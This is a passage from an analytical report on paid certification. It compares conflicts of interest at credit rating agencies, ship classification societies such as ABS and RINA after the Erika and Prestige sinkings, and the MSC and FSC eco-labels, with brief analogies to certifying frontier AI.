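None of this proves that the agency was trying to please its clients, but the banks that arranged CDOs had unusual power over it. They could use its software beforehand to see what rating a design would probably get. If they disagreed with the agency, they could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another one. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang accept that the evidence of misconduct was mostly a few embarrassing emails among more than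 two million. But if most bias is unconscious, as Moore and colleagues argue, the emails may have contained little evidence of it.

Researchers disagree on whether the banks shopped for the best rating or the agencies competed by relaxing their standards. *The Credit Rating Crisis* finds that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which suggests shopping. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* finds that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one. It also finds that agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. If the agencies were responding to each other in this way, requiring a second rating would not have protected investors.

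### How much of the 2008 failure was due to payment?

In November 2007 alone, agencies made more than 2,000 downgrades of structured products, and 500 of these tranches fell by more than ten notches. None of the studies measures how much of this was due to payment, bad models or regulation. The effect of S&P's switch was a fifth of a category on ordinary bonds, which is much too small to account for the downgrades. A fall from AAA to BBB, by comparison, is three full categories. Becker and Milbourn also warn that their results have limited application to the crisis, because Fitch already had a large share of the market for structured products.

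Still, payment could have had a larger effect on CDOs. A company's public accounts limit how far an agency can stretch its rating, while a CDO's rating depended on assumptions that few outsiders could check. Griffin and Tang found that some of the error came from decisions the agency made after running its model. About five in six of these decisions favoured the issuer, whereas honest mistakes should have been more evenly split.

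The models were also wrong, and would have been under any system of payment. They underestimated how far house prices could fall everywhere at once, and because of fraud and careless lending, many mortgages were worse than they looked on paper. An agency that had followed its model exactly would still have given AAA ratings to tranches that failed. S&P's president said that virtually no one had anticipated the collapse, which may be true but does not explain why the agency went beyond its model.

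Others put more weight on regulation. The law professor Frank Partnoy argued in a 2009 paper, which *CDO Ratings and Systemic Instability* cites, that overdependence on rating agencies was a primary cause of the crisis. If rules let a bank hold less capital against AAA debt, the bank has a reason to buy whatever AAA-rated debt yields the most, and buyers of carbon credits had a similar incentive.

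A plausible reading is that bad models and regulation explain most of the failure's scale, while payment and competition help explain why agencies so often resolved doubts in the issuer's favour.

### When reputation works

Like other paid certifiers, rating agencies have long defended themselves by pointing to their reputations. A Moody's executive said in 1995 that preserving the company's track record was its "bread and butter". A study cited by Becker and Milbourn gives this argument some support. It found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest in ratings between 1997 and 2002, when Fitch was only beginning to grow.

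Concern for reputation restrains a rating agency most when the agency expects large profits for many years and investors soon discover its mistakes. Neither condition held well for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). Investors can compare an agency's corporate bond ratings with a long history of defaults, but CDOs had no comparable record. The CDO market was also growing so fast that agencies may have valued immediate income from lenient ratings more than their future reputation. Moody's annual revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to $2.26 billion in 2007.

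Competition can also improve a rater's work. Becker and Milbourn mention research finding that insurance companies' ratings became more informative when S&P began to compete with the established agency, A.M. Best. Competition among stock analysts also seems to improve their forecasts. Investors pay for those forecasts indirectly and learn within months whether they were right.

The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the issuer-pays model on the ground that higher-rated securities defaulted less often than lower-rated ones, even in the markets that collapsed. That shows the ratings contained some information. But a pension fund that may buy only AAA debt needs the rating to indicate the same default risk as before, and the higher default rate on BBB debt doesn't show that it did.

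### Investors have conflicts too

Going back to charging investors would not remove the incentive to inflate ratings. In a draft paper, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) finds that Egan-Jones, an American agency that charged investors, tended to upgrade corporate bonds with higher yields. An insurer that wants to own such a bond gains from an upgrade because it can then earn the higher yield while holding less capital. This conflict comes from regulation rather than issuers' fees, and it would disappear if capital rules stopped referring to ratings.

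S&P's ratings were lower before 1974, when it charged investors, which shows that charging investors can also make an agency stricter. The two findings are compatible if investors wanted accuracy then but now often want ratings that permit them to buy. Investors who already hold a bond also dislike downgrades, which reduce its value. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends".

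The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) raises two more problems. A large investor might provide much of an agency's income and would profit from a low rating on a bond it had bet against. And since ratings sold to subscribers are usually private, outsiders are less likely to notice bias. One alternative would require everyone who holds a rated security to pay for the rating, with auditors checking that they did. This would solve the photocopying problem and spread payment widely, but holders would still not want their bonds downgraded.

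### The board that Congress did not create

In May 2010 the US Senate voted to take the choice of rater away from issuers of structured products. Under an amendment by Senator Al Franken, an issuer would have had to ask a new Credit Rating Agency Board for its initial rating, and the board would have picked the agency. Issuers would have continued to pay, so the proposal closely followed the view that who chooses the rater matters more than who pays.

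Investor representatives would have held a majority of the board's seats, with at least one seat each for issuers, rating agencies and an independent member. The board could have assigned agencies by lottery or rota, but could not have considered the issuer's preference. It would have evaluated each agency every year and could have given more work to those that performed well, which would have restored the reward for accuracy that a simple lottery removes. Agencies would have set their own fees, within reason, unless the board made rules about them.

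Under the plan, an issuer could still have bought ratings from agencies of its choice once it had its assigned rating. It would have had to tell investors which rating was assigned, but a fund whose rules required only a AAA rating might have accepted either kind.

The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, replaced the board with a study. After the study, the SEC was to set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", which allowed it to do nothing. Its staff received 32 comment letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. The Financial Services Roundtable, which represented large financial companies, called the board "costly, imperfect, and untested". The staff's *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) compared the board with other options, but the only next step it recommended was a public discussion, according to the law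 firm Orrick. The SEC held that discussion in May 2013 and has never created the board. The instruction to study and set up an assignment system is still in the U.S. Code, under *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*.

Lobbying probably helped to defeat the plan, but the plan also had practical problems. Three agencies had issued about 94% of the outstanding ratings of structured products, so a lottery would have either picked mostly from those three or sent difficult work to firms with little experience. Investors might also have mistaken an assigned rating for a government guarantee, and the Senate's text required a disclaimer on every such rating. A board for AI certifiers would face both problems.

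### Disclosure, rotation and supervision

American regulators relied on disclosure instead. Under the SEC's Rule 17g-5, an issuer that hires an agency to rate a structured product must make the same information available to other agencies, so that they can publish unsolicited ratings, which nobody has paid for. Wang and Xu's theory supports this approach because unsolicited ratings limit what an issuer can hide, but an agency still has to find the money to produce them.

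The European Union went further in 2013 with Regulation 462/2013, which requires issuers of structured products to hire at least two agencies. For re-securitisations, which bundle together slices of earlier bundles, it also limits an agency to four years of rating new products backed by the same originator's assets. Some evidence supports such rotation. In *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) finds that companies with longer relationships with an agency have better ratings but do not default less often. However, rotation does not prevent ratings shopping, because the issuer still chooses the replacement agency.

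Supervision also increased, which bears on the dispute between Weil, who blames issuers' freedom to shop for ratings, and Hadfield and Clark, who blame weak oversight. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* studies government ratings from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, as Weil would expect. But agencies were less inclined to inflate ratings for the sake of market share when they faced regulatory pressure, which is consistent with Hadfield and Clark's view.

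Under American law, supervisors may check whether a rating agency follows its own methods, but they may not regulate the methods or the ratings themselves, as Kane (2020), then head of the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, explained in a speech. An examiner might therefore catch an agency that ignored its own AAA standard, but could not make it use a better assumption about house prices.

### Private ratings

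Issuers still normally pay for their ratings. S&P, Moody's and Fitch account for about 95% of outstanding ratings from SEC-registered agencies. The main change is the growth of private ratings, which only the issuer and selected investors see. Swedroe's *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks* reports that American life insurers held $46 billion of privately rated bonds in 2018 and $481 billion in 2025. Insurers can use these ratings to calculate how much capital they need.

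Swedroe describes a June 2026 study in which Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi compared bonds with the same grade held by 650 insurers. Bonds with private ratings were about twice as likely to suffer a serious loss of value within a year. The gap was larger among bonds from the same issuer, so riskier companies cannot be the whole explanation. Since issuers commonly pay for public ratings too, the result suggests that secrecy makes the conflict worse. But different agencies dominate the two markets. Three smaller ones, KBRA, DBRS Morningstar and Egan-Jones, supply about 86% of insurers' private ratings, and their analysts have less experience on average.

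KBRA replies that it uses the same methods, staff and committees for both kinds of rating, and that the client decides whether to publish. A critic would worry about that last point, because it lets the client decide whether outsiders can check the agency's work.

Egan-Jones issued more than 3,200 private ratings in 2025 with about 25 analysts, according to Realtid's *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*, a Swedish report based partly on the Financial Times. That is about one rating per analyst every two working days. The company's founder, Sean Egan, attributes this pace to investment in technology, including AI, and says the company brings competition to a market that three agencies dominate. The investment firms Blue Owl, Carlyle and Apollo say in fund documents that they do not accept Egan-Jones ratings.

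## Ship classification: private certifiers acting for governments

Shipowners choose and pay the private bodies that certify their ships, much as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies. But a shipowner who changes certifiers generally still has to make the repairs the previous one ordered. Officials in foreign ports also inspect the ships, and serious failures, such as a tanker breaking in two, are hard to hide. These checks make shipping a good place to look at whether paid certification can work when mistakes harm third parties.

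### Who relies on the certificate

A classification society writes technical rules for ships and certifies the ships that meet them. A certified ship is "in class". The owner pays for the inspections, known as surveys, but insurers and coastal states also rely on the results. Insurers generally want a ship to be in class before they cover it, and coastal states can't examine every tanker that passes.

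The same society often works for a government as well. Treaties on safety and pollution require certificates from the flag state, the country that registers the ship. Many flag states delegate this work to a society, which is then called a "recognized organization". The EU recognises 11 of the more than 50 classification societies worldwide, according to the European Maritime Safety Agency's *Classification societies*. EU countries may delegate only to those 11. A surveyor typically does the society's and the government's work at the same time.

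The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), a nonprofit founded in 1862, is one of the largest classification societies. It has no shareholders, but it still needs shipowners to hire it.

### A tanker tries to change society

Suppose a surveyor measures a 17-year-old tanker's steel with ultrasound and finds a badly corroded ballast tank. The society imposes a "condition of class" requiring the owner to replace the steel by 30 June. The work would cost $2 million, and the owner lets the date pass. The tanker now faces suspension under the *Procedure for Suspension and Reinstatement or Withdrawal of Class* (2019) of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), to which the leading societies belong. The owner therefore applies to a second society.

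IACS's *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021) gives the second society two working days to notify the first, which then has two working days to send a list of overdue surveys and repairs. Because the tanker is at least 15 years old, the first society must oversee the overdue repair to completion before the second can issue even an interim certificate. If the ship were younger, the second society could oversee the repair, but to the first society's specification. The second society must also do its own entry survey. According to Lloyd's Register's *Transfer of class*, a tanker this old needs a full special or intermediate survey, including docking. The owner would therefore pay for both the repair and the move. IACS issued a revised version of the procedure in November 2024.

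An owner who applies before 30 June can transfer the tanker to a new society without first doing the repair. The deadline carries over into the new society's records, but the new society judges whether the work is good enough. An owner who expects next year's survey to go badly can leave before anyone has found the corrosion. The rule therefore makes it hard to escape a particular order, but a society can still lose business if it is known to be strict.

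The IACS procedure also binds only societies checked under the IACS quality scheme. An owner can use a society outside the scheme if the flag state and insurer will accept its certificate. The International Maritime Organization, in its *Guidelines for Administrations to Ensure the Adequacy of Transfer of Class-Related Matters*, asks flag states to apply a similar rule to all the societies they use. But the condition of fleets varies widely between flag states. Between 2023 and 2025, inspectors in European and Canadian ports detained Danish ships in 1.3% of inspections and Cameroonian ships in 32%, according to figures in the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Paris MoU, the agreement under which those countries inspect foreign ships.

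### The Erika

The *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker registered in Malta, broke up off Brittany in December 1999 with 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board. The Italian society RINA had certified the ship both for its owner and for the Maltese government. Experts appointed by the French courts blamed severe corrosion in the ballast tanks. They said the corrosion was far beyond what a classification society should accept and that RINA should have found it during its surveys that year, according to ITIC's *ERIKA* (2024).

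Like RINA, Total, the oil company that chartered the *Erika*, missed the danger, even though it had its own inspection procedure, known as vetting. The French courts found that a proper vetting would have shown that the ship was unfit for Atlantic storms, according to the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments. The owner did not pay Total for a favourable verdict, so such a failure can happen without a certifier's conflict of interest. But Total had a different reason to overlook problems, because it wanted its cargo moved.

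The courts convicted RINA of causing pollution and held it liable for damages. France's highest court upheld this in 2012 and removed Total's exemption from civil liability. The IOPC Funds (2019), which compensate victims of oil spills, report that victims in the criminal case received €203.8 million, including €4.3 million for purely ecological damage. RINA paid €35.8 million. That is a large penalty for a certifier, but only about 7% of the total damage, which ITIC puts at about €500 million.

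### The Prestige

The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) classed the tanker *Prestige* throughout its life, from its launch in 1976. ABS surveyors in China passed it after repairs in May 2001, and ABS renewed its certificate for five years. Another ABS surveyor passed it in May 2002. That November it suffered a structural failure, and it sank off Spain six days later.

Spain sued the classification society ABS in the United States and lost. Spain's lawyers conceded that classification societies should not be liable for ordinary negligence, so they had to show that ABS had been reckless. In *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, found too little evidence of recklessness. It did not decide whether a society owes any duty to a coastal state.

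The evidence is still useful for understanding how societies compete. After the *Erika* sank, ABS proposed that the leading societies jointly adopt stricter rules for old tankers, and said the changes were needed immediately. The other societies rejected some proposals and delayed or weakened others. A rule requiring two surveyors at major surveys took effect on 1 July 2001, six weeks after the last major survey of the *Prestige*, where no more than one surveyor was present at a time. ABS did not adopt any of its proposals on its own. It may have feared losing owners to less demanding societies, but the court did not establish why it waited. The court also found no proof that any of the proposed rules addressed an obvious danger that ABS had ignored.

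Spain cited a dispute from 2000 as a more direct sign of pressure. A surveyor in Dubai had disagreed with the operators of the *Prestige* about its condition, and his supervisors had not supported him. This looks like the kind of incident critics of paid certification fear. But Spain had to prove that ABS officials in the United States were reckless, and it had no evidence that they were involved, so the court did not examine what the Dubai supervisors were thinking.

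An ABS subsidiary also sold shipowners a computer analysis that predicted where a ship's structure would weaken. The subsidiary had analysed two tankers built to essentially the same plans as the *Prestige*, whose owners had never bought the service. ABS did not give the results to the *Prestige*'s surveyors. ABS's chief surveyor testified that sister ships wear differently, and Spain did not show that the three ships had similar histories.

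France sued ABS too, and ABS claimed to share the legal immunity of the Bahamas, the flag state. In 2019 France's highest court ruled that a society can claim this immunity when it issues certificates for a government, but not when it classes a ship under its contract with the owner, according to the CMI Database. Delegation by a government can therefore reduce a certifier's liability, even when the same surveyor inspects the ship for both purposes. The EU's Court of Justice was less protective in 2020, when it allowed victims of a sinking to sue RINA in Italy despite its claim of immunity, according to Agence Europe's *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel*. The ship, the Panamanian *Al-Salam Boccaccio 98*, sank in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people.

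### What European law changed

The EU already had common rules for classification societies when the *Erika* sank, and tightened them over the following decade. *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* made much of the IACS transfer procedure legally binding on EU-recognised societies. When a ship changes society, the old society must hand over the ship's complete file, and the new one may not issue certificates until the owner has completed all overdue repairs as the old society specified. Societies have 72 hours to report overdue surveys and repairs to a database used by port inspectors.

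Under the regulation, a society must also not depend substantially on a single company for its revenue, and shipowners and shipbuilders must not control it. The revenue rule is feasible in an industry with thousands of ships, but a certifier of frontier AI with three clients could hardly comply.

The European Commission, with the member state concerned, must assess each society at least every two years. EMSA carries out the inspections, which can cover offices anywhere in the world. It visited ABS's Shanghai office in March 2026 and sent its final report in July, according to its *Chronological list of inspections of Recognised Organisations* (2026). The Commission can order a society to correct its faults, fine it up to 5% of its average yearly turnover, or withdraw its recognition. It must withdraw recognition from a society that tries to get a fine reimbursed.

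Suppose a society classes 5,000 ships that all pay the same yearly fee, so that the maximum fine equals a year's fees from 250 ships. The owner of one ship, who would otherwise stay for ten years, threatens to leave unless the society waives a repair. Insisting on the repair would lose the society ten years' fees from that ship, so the maximum fine deters it from giving in if the chance of being fined is above 4%. For an owner with ten ships, the chance must be above 40%. If the owner has 50 ships, even a certain fine costs less than losing the client, and only the threat of losing recognition or of other damage to its business would deter the society.

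The Commission seems to have relied mainly on cooperation. According to the European Parliament's *Common rules and standards for ship inspection and survey organisations*, the Commission praised the societies' open and effective cooperation in a 2016 report, and no member state had by then notified the Commission of a ship showing evidence of particularly negligent behaviour by a society. The threat of penalties may have been working, or governments may have been reluctant to accuse the societies they had hired.

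### What port inspectors find

Paris MoU inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained ships 688 times. They also record whether the society that certified a ship shares responsibility for the faults that led to its detention. In 2018 they found a society partly responsible in 97 of 566 detentions, or 17%, according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*. The table covers selected societies from 2023 to 2025, with rates calculated from the Paris MoU's figures.

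| Society | Inspections | Detentions linked to the society | Rate | Official rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% | High |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | 539 | 14 | 2.6% | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | Low |
| Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping | 106 | 6 | 5.7% | Low |

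The official ratings are less demanding than they look. A society with *N* inspections gets the top rating if its detentions stay below

*0.02 × N − 0.5 − z × √(0.02 × 0.98 × N)*

where *z* allows for chance. The formula treats a detention rate of 2% as acceptable, although the average in 2025 was 0.43%. For ABS the limit was 107 detentions, so it could have had 20 times as many as it did and kept its rating. The Paris MoU plans to introduce a new method in July 2027. It also reports a "measurable decline in the quality of certain ROs" (recognized organizations), which has not yet changed their ratings.

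These figures can't show how much payment affects surveys, because owners pay all the societies, which leaves no unpaid group for comparison. They also don't prove that ABS's surveyors are 70 times as good as Hellas's. Careful owners may prefer well-known societies, while owners of old ships use any society that will accept them. Inspectors also choose ships partly by risk, and have to judge whether a fault was the society's responsibility. Some ships never appear in the figures because they pass through European waters without calling at a port.

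Six large societies, each with a detention rate below 0.5%, account for 87% of the inspections in the Paris MoU's three-year table. This counts against the strongest version of the case against fees, in which owners simply seek out the most lenient society, because lenient societies would then have most of the business. A detained ship earns nothing, so many owners probably want a certificate that port inspectors trust. Some owners may still shop for certification among the small societies with poor records.

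### Which checks need frequent failures?

Port inspections are the closest thing in shipping to the back-checks in Gujarat, because someone the owner didn't hire looks at the same ship. They can reveal faults without an accident, but only if the faults are common and visible. Faulty fire doors and similar openings accounted for 1,609 of the 51,797 deficiencies recorded in 2025. An inspector is much less likely to find thin steel inside a tank. The structural failure of the *Prestige* began in a tank that even ABS's surveyor had not inspected that year.

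Insurers have money at stake, but they need a history of claims to tell a good classification society from a bad one. In July 2026 Steamship Mutual, the liability insurer involved in the *Erika* settlement, told its members about the new performance lists (Steamship Mutual's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2025 Published* (2026)). But a treaty caps what a shipowner normally has to pay for an oil spill, which also limits the insurer's financial interest in preventing the largest spills.

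One disaster is enough for a lawsuit if investigators can trace it to the certifier. They could do so with the *Erika* because the corroded tanks belonged to a known ship with survey records, but the final judgment still came almost 13 years after the sinking. Accidents also help improve the rules, especially when they are not catastrophic. In December 2000 the tanker *Castor* suffered a major structural failure, and ABS's inquiry recommended yearly inspections of the type of tank that later failed on the *Prestige*. ABS had not made the change by the *Prestige*'s last survey, seven months after the inquiry reported.

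European supervision is the check that depends least on failures, because EMSA can examine a society's offices, staff and records even if none of its ships has sunk. It would therefore transfer most easily to frontier AI, where disasters may be rare. But the Commission also uses accident records and port inspections to decide which societies to examine closely and whether to withdraw recognition. Without that evidence, it would have to judge societies by their procedures alone, and the carbon board's experience suggests that a certifier can follow its procedures and still reach the wrong answer.

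## Forest and fishery labels paid for by producers

Ship classification societies certify ships against their own rules, but the two best-known environmental labels separate rule-writing from certification. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), whose logo appears on wood and paper, and the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), whose blue fish appears on seafood, write the standards. Private certifiers, supervised by an accreditor, do the inspecting. Defenders say this keeps the councils out of decisions about individual producers, but both councils earn more when more producers pass.

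### Where the money goes

A group of trawler owners that wants to sell its fish under the MSC label chooses a certifier and pays for the assessment and yearly audits. *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013) cites an MSC estimate that most certifications cost between $15,000 and $120,000. None of this money goes to the MSC, which is paid later, when a company puts the blue label on its packets and pays a royalty based on the volume of seafood.

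The MSC earned 93.2% of its £36.9 million income from royalties in the year to March 2026, according to its *Progress and Partnership in Sustainable Seafood*. Companies sold 1.5 million tonnes of labelled seafood that year, so the average royalty was about £23 a tonne. The MSC puts 5% of its royalties into a fund that gives grants to fisheries for research and improvements.

Charitable foundations used to provide most of the Marine Stewardship Council's (MSC) money. Royalties from sales of labelled fish rose from 7% of its budget in 2006 to 49.4% in 2011, according to Christian and colleagues. The MSC now depends on these sales and is almost independent of donors.

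Each quarter, the FSC bills certifiers for an "annual administration fee" based on the certificates they manage, and the certifiers recover the cost from their clients. When the FSC raised the fee by 5.7% for 2026, in line with inflation, it asked certifiers to tell their clients and adjust their prices (FSC, 2025). The fee brought in $69.9 million in 2024, or 86% of revenue, according to the FSC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). Another 10% came from Assurance Services International (ASI), the accreditor, which the FSC owns. Donations came to $49,000.

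| Payment | Who pays | Who receives it | When it grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments and audits | The forest owner, fishery or manufacturer | The certifier | When the certifier wins and keeps clients |
| Accreditation charges | The certifier | ASI | When there is more supervision to do |
| FSC yearly fee | The certifier, which passes it on | FSC | When there are more or larger certificates |
| MSC royalty | The company that uses the label | MSC | When shops sell more labelled seafood |

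The FSC receives a fee for each certificate, whichever certifier issues it. Its income stays the same if a forest owner leaves a strict certifier for a lenient one, but falls if the owner loses the certificate altogether. The FSC can therefore suspend a bad certifier and lose little income, provided the certifier's clients move to another. It would lose much more if all its certifiers became strict and withdrew certificates.

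The fees from one forest usually make up little of the Forest Stewardship Council's (FSC) budget. FSC's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records 1,678 certificates for forest management in 2025 and 68,037 for companies that process or trade the wood. But those companies need a supply of certified wood, so a rule that excluded many forests could also cost the FSC fees from sawmills and printers.

The MSC depends heavily on a few kinds of fish, with whitefish and tuna making up about three-quarters of the seafood sold under its label. If a tougher standard drove out the fisheries that supply a fifth of its labelled sales, the MSC would lose about £7 million a year. The £46.6 million it held in March 2026 would cover that loss for more than six years, so it could afford to be stricter than its yearly income suggests.

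### How a fishery passes

A certifier scores a fishery on indicators under three principles, which cover the fish stock, the ecosystem and management. The fishery needs at least 60 out of 100 on every indicator and an average of 80 under each principle. If an indicator scores between 60 and 80, the certifier sets a condition that should raise the score to 80 within five years.

A small difference in judgement can therefore decide the result. Suppose a principle has five equally weighted indicators, and a certifier scores them 65, 75, 80, 85 and 90. The average is 79 and the fishery fails. If the certifier had scored the second indicator 80 instead of 75, the average would have been 80 and the fishery would have passed.

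Christian and colleagues argue that certifiers have an incentive to be generous, since fisheries choose them and a pass leads to years of audits and reassessments. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010) raises the same concern.

Outsiders who disagree with a verdict have 15 working days to object, according to the MSC. The MSC then chooses an adjudicator, typically a lawyer, from a list to review the case. Under the rules that Christian and colleagues describe, objectors had to show a serious procedural fault and a score that "no reasonable certification body could have reached". The adjudicator did not decide whether the fishery was sustainable. Even after a successful objection, the certifier made the final recommendation.

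This test leaves plenty of room for certification shopping. If reasonable certifiers might score an indicator anywhere between 70 and 80, a fishery can hire the one most likely to give it 80, and any objection to that score should fail.

### Nineteen objections

Opponents had filed 19 formal objections by the time Christian and colleagues wrote, and only one had prevented a fishery from being certified. Marine Scotland, a government agency, filed the successful objection against a Faroese mackerel fishery after the Faroe Islands had left international talks and set their own catch limit. Fisheries certified despite objections made up 12% of certified fisheries but 35% of the certified catch. About half of this catch was Bering Sea pollock, so the 35% figure depends heavily on one fishery.

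It is hard to tell from this record how many verdicts were wrong. The test favours the certifier, so good objections may fail. But several of the critics worked for groups that had filed objections, including Oceana and the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition. According to WholeFoods Magazine, the MSC replied that objections are not simply won or lost, and that most of the contested fisheries made changes. In Mexico, for example, objectors reached an agreement with a sardine fishery before the adjudicator ruled. But Danish conservationists withdrew their objection to a mussel fishery because of the cost. The MSC cut the maximum fee from £15,000 to £5,000 in August 2010.

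The cases also suggest different causes. In the Faroese case, Christian and colleagues accuse the certifier, Det Norske Veritas, of flagrantly inflating scores. The UN's carbon board had suspended the same company in 2008, yet the ships it certifies now have a good record in European ports. The conditions under which a certifier works may therefore matter more than which company it is.

In another case, the certifier of a Pacific hake fishery did not account for a 2009 study that found the stock at greater risk than earlier work had suggested. The adjudicator accepted this because the study had appeared during the assessment. A certifier with no financial interest could have followed the same rule.

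Conservation groups objected to the certification of New Zealand hoki in 2001 and 2006, partly because trawls damage the seabed and catch seabirds. They lost both times, and the fishery won recertification again in February 2026. Christian and colleagues consider most bottom trawling unsustainable. If they are right, the problem is a standard that allows it, and changing who pays the certifier would not help.

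### Are certified fish stocks healthy?

*Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood* (Froese and Proelss, 2012) compared certified stocks with internationally agreed limits. Of the MSC stocks, 11% had no suitable data. Of the rest, 31% were both too small and still being overfished.

The MSC rejected this. Agnew, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Rebuttal to Froese and Proelss ''Evaluation and legal assessment of certified seafood''*, examined 45 certified stocks and found none overfished. Much of the disagreement was about the definition of "overfished". Scientists estimate the stock size that would support the largest catch year after year. Froese and Proelss called a stock overfished if it was below that size, while Agnew and colleagues usually set the threshold at about half of it. If the estimated size is 100,000 tonnes, a stock of 70,000 tonnes is overfished by the first definition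 but only "depleted" by the second.

The MSC's definition has some merit, because even a well-run stock varies naturally and sometimes falls below its best size. But the definition does not settle whether boats are catching too many fish now, which both sides measured the same way. Froese and Proelss replied that, by the rebuttal's own analysis, 16% of the 45 stocks were subject to overfishing and 27% were depleted. That is much better than their original estimate, but still awkward for a label meant to identify sustainable fish.

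*Eco-Label Conveys Reliable Information on Fish Stock Health to Seafood Consumers* (Gutiérrez, Valencia and colleagues, 2012) defended the MSC label by comparing fisheries that later won certification with those that stopped after a confidential preliminary assessment. The certified fisheries caught fish at 67% of the maximum sustainable rate on average, and the others at 92%. The study estimated that certified seafood was three to five times less likely to come from harmful fishing. David Agnew, the MSC's director of standards, was a co-author.

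This is reasonable evidence that the label gives shoppers some information. Credit ratings were informative in the same way, because AAA debt defaulted less often than BBB debt even when both ratings were too high. It is weaker evidence that certification improves fishing, because healthier fisheries may be more willing to apply. The MSC lists 675 improvements at fisheries in its programme over the past three years, but the list can't show how many would have happened without certification.

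Governments around the Northeast Atlantic have failed for years to agree on how to divide the catch of mackerel, herring and blue whiting. Mackerel catches exceeded scientific advice by an average of 32% over the past decade, and the fisheries for all three species lost certification, according to MSC's *Makrele, Altanto-Skandischer Hering und Blauer Wittling unter doppeltem Druck durch Überfischung* (2026). This suggests that certifiers don't always protect their clients and that the MSC doesn't always protect its royalties. But scientists publish both the recommended catch and the actual one, so this problem was unusually hard to overlook. A certifier that misjudged the effect of nets on dolphins might be much less likely to be found out.

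### The postponed fishery standard

If royalties influence the MSC, the effect is more likely to show in its rules than in a single certification decision. In 2022 it launched Version 3 of its fisheries standard, with tougher requirements on shark finning and lost fishing gear and a new method for judging evidence. In January 2024, after hearing from certifiers and fisheries, it let certified fisheries keep using the old version until November 2030 (MSC's *Marine Stewardship Council revises approach to Fisheries Standard implementation* (2024)). New applicants could use the old version until February 2026.

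The MSC said fisheries and government agencies might not have the data that the new method required (MSC). Steve Devitt, who represents five certified Canadian fisheries, welcomed the delay in implementing the new standard and said a previously certified fishery had failed a trial assessment (SeafoodSource, *Problems with Marine Stewardship Council's Version 3.0 standard forces delay in implementation*). Make Stewardship Count, a coalition of more than 90 conservation groups, experts and academics, opposed the delay (SeaChoice, *New MSC standard delayed*). Kate O'Connell of the Animal Welfare Institute feared the MSC was "caving to industry pressure" (SeafoodSource, *Marine Stewardship Council fisheries head Jay Lugar clarifies revision process*).

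The trial could have failed because the standard was too strict to be workable or because it was finally strict enough to exclude weak fisheries, so the failure doesn't show which side is right. The timing gives the critics some support, because fisheries may avoid some of the 2022 requirements for years. In 2025 the MSC moved publication of the revised standard to early 2027 (MSC (2025)). *MSC seeks feedback on fisheries standards* (Strong (2026)) reports that the MSC now plans to publish a Version 4 in September 2027 and begin using it six months later.

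Although the proposals are partly a retreat, the MSC also wants more rigorous assessments of how fishing affects endangered species, and says it will align its rules on independent observers with international practice. Environmental groups, fisheries and certifiers helped to draft the proposals, and a public consultation runs until 8 December 2026.

### Votes and failures in the forests

The FSC gives its critics more formal power than the MSC does. Its members belong to an economic, a social or an environmental chamber, and each chamber has a third of the votes. Within each chamber, the votes are split equally between members from richer and poorer countries. Timber companies therefore can't outvote environmentalists and community groups, even though producers ultimately pay for most of the organisation. At the MSC, a board of trustees makes the decisions, and a council that includes both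 industry and conservationists only advises it.

Equal voting in the FSC has not prevented serious disputes. Greenpeace International, a founding member, let its membership lapse in 2018, arguing that the FSC did not protect forests consistently, especially in countries with weak governance. Some national Greenpeace offices remained members. The complaint was partly about how compliance is checked, since a standard that works in Sweden may fail where officials take bribes and certifiers rely on those officials' documents.

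*Flatpåcked Forests* (2020), a report by the campaign group Earthsight, alleged that FSC-certified forestry enterprises in Ukraine had felled trees illegally and that some of the wood had ended up in IKEA furniture. IKEA denied using illegal timber. In *Deforestation Inc.* (2023), the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists identified hundreds of certified companies that had been accused of environmental or other wrongdoing. Some accusations may be false, and tens of thousands of companies hold certificates, so we can't infer from these cases how often certifiers fail. But the cases do show that certification and yearly audits may miss things that journalists can find.

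Studies of the forests themselves give mixed results. Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) compared areas around certified and similar uncertified logging operations in Indonesian Borneo. They estimated that certification reduced deforestation by five percentage points between 2000 and 2008, but found more gaps inside the remaining forest. Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) followed certified and uncertified forests in Mexico and found no clear effect on deforestation. Their result does not rule out other benefits, such as better treatment of workers or less damage from logging.

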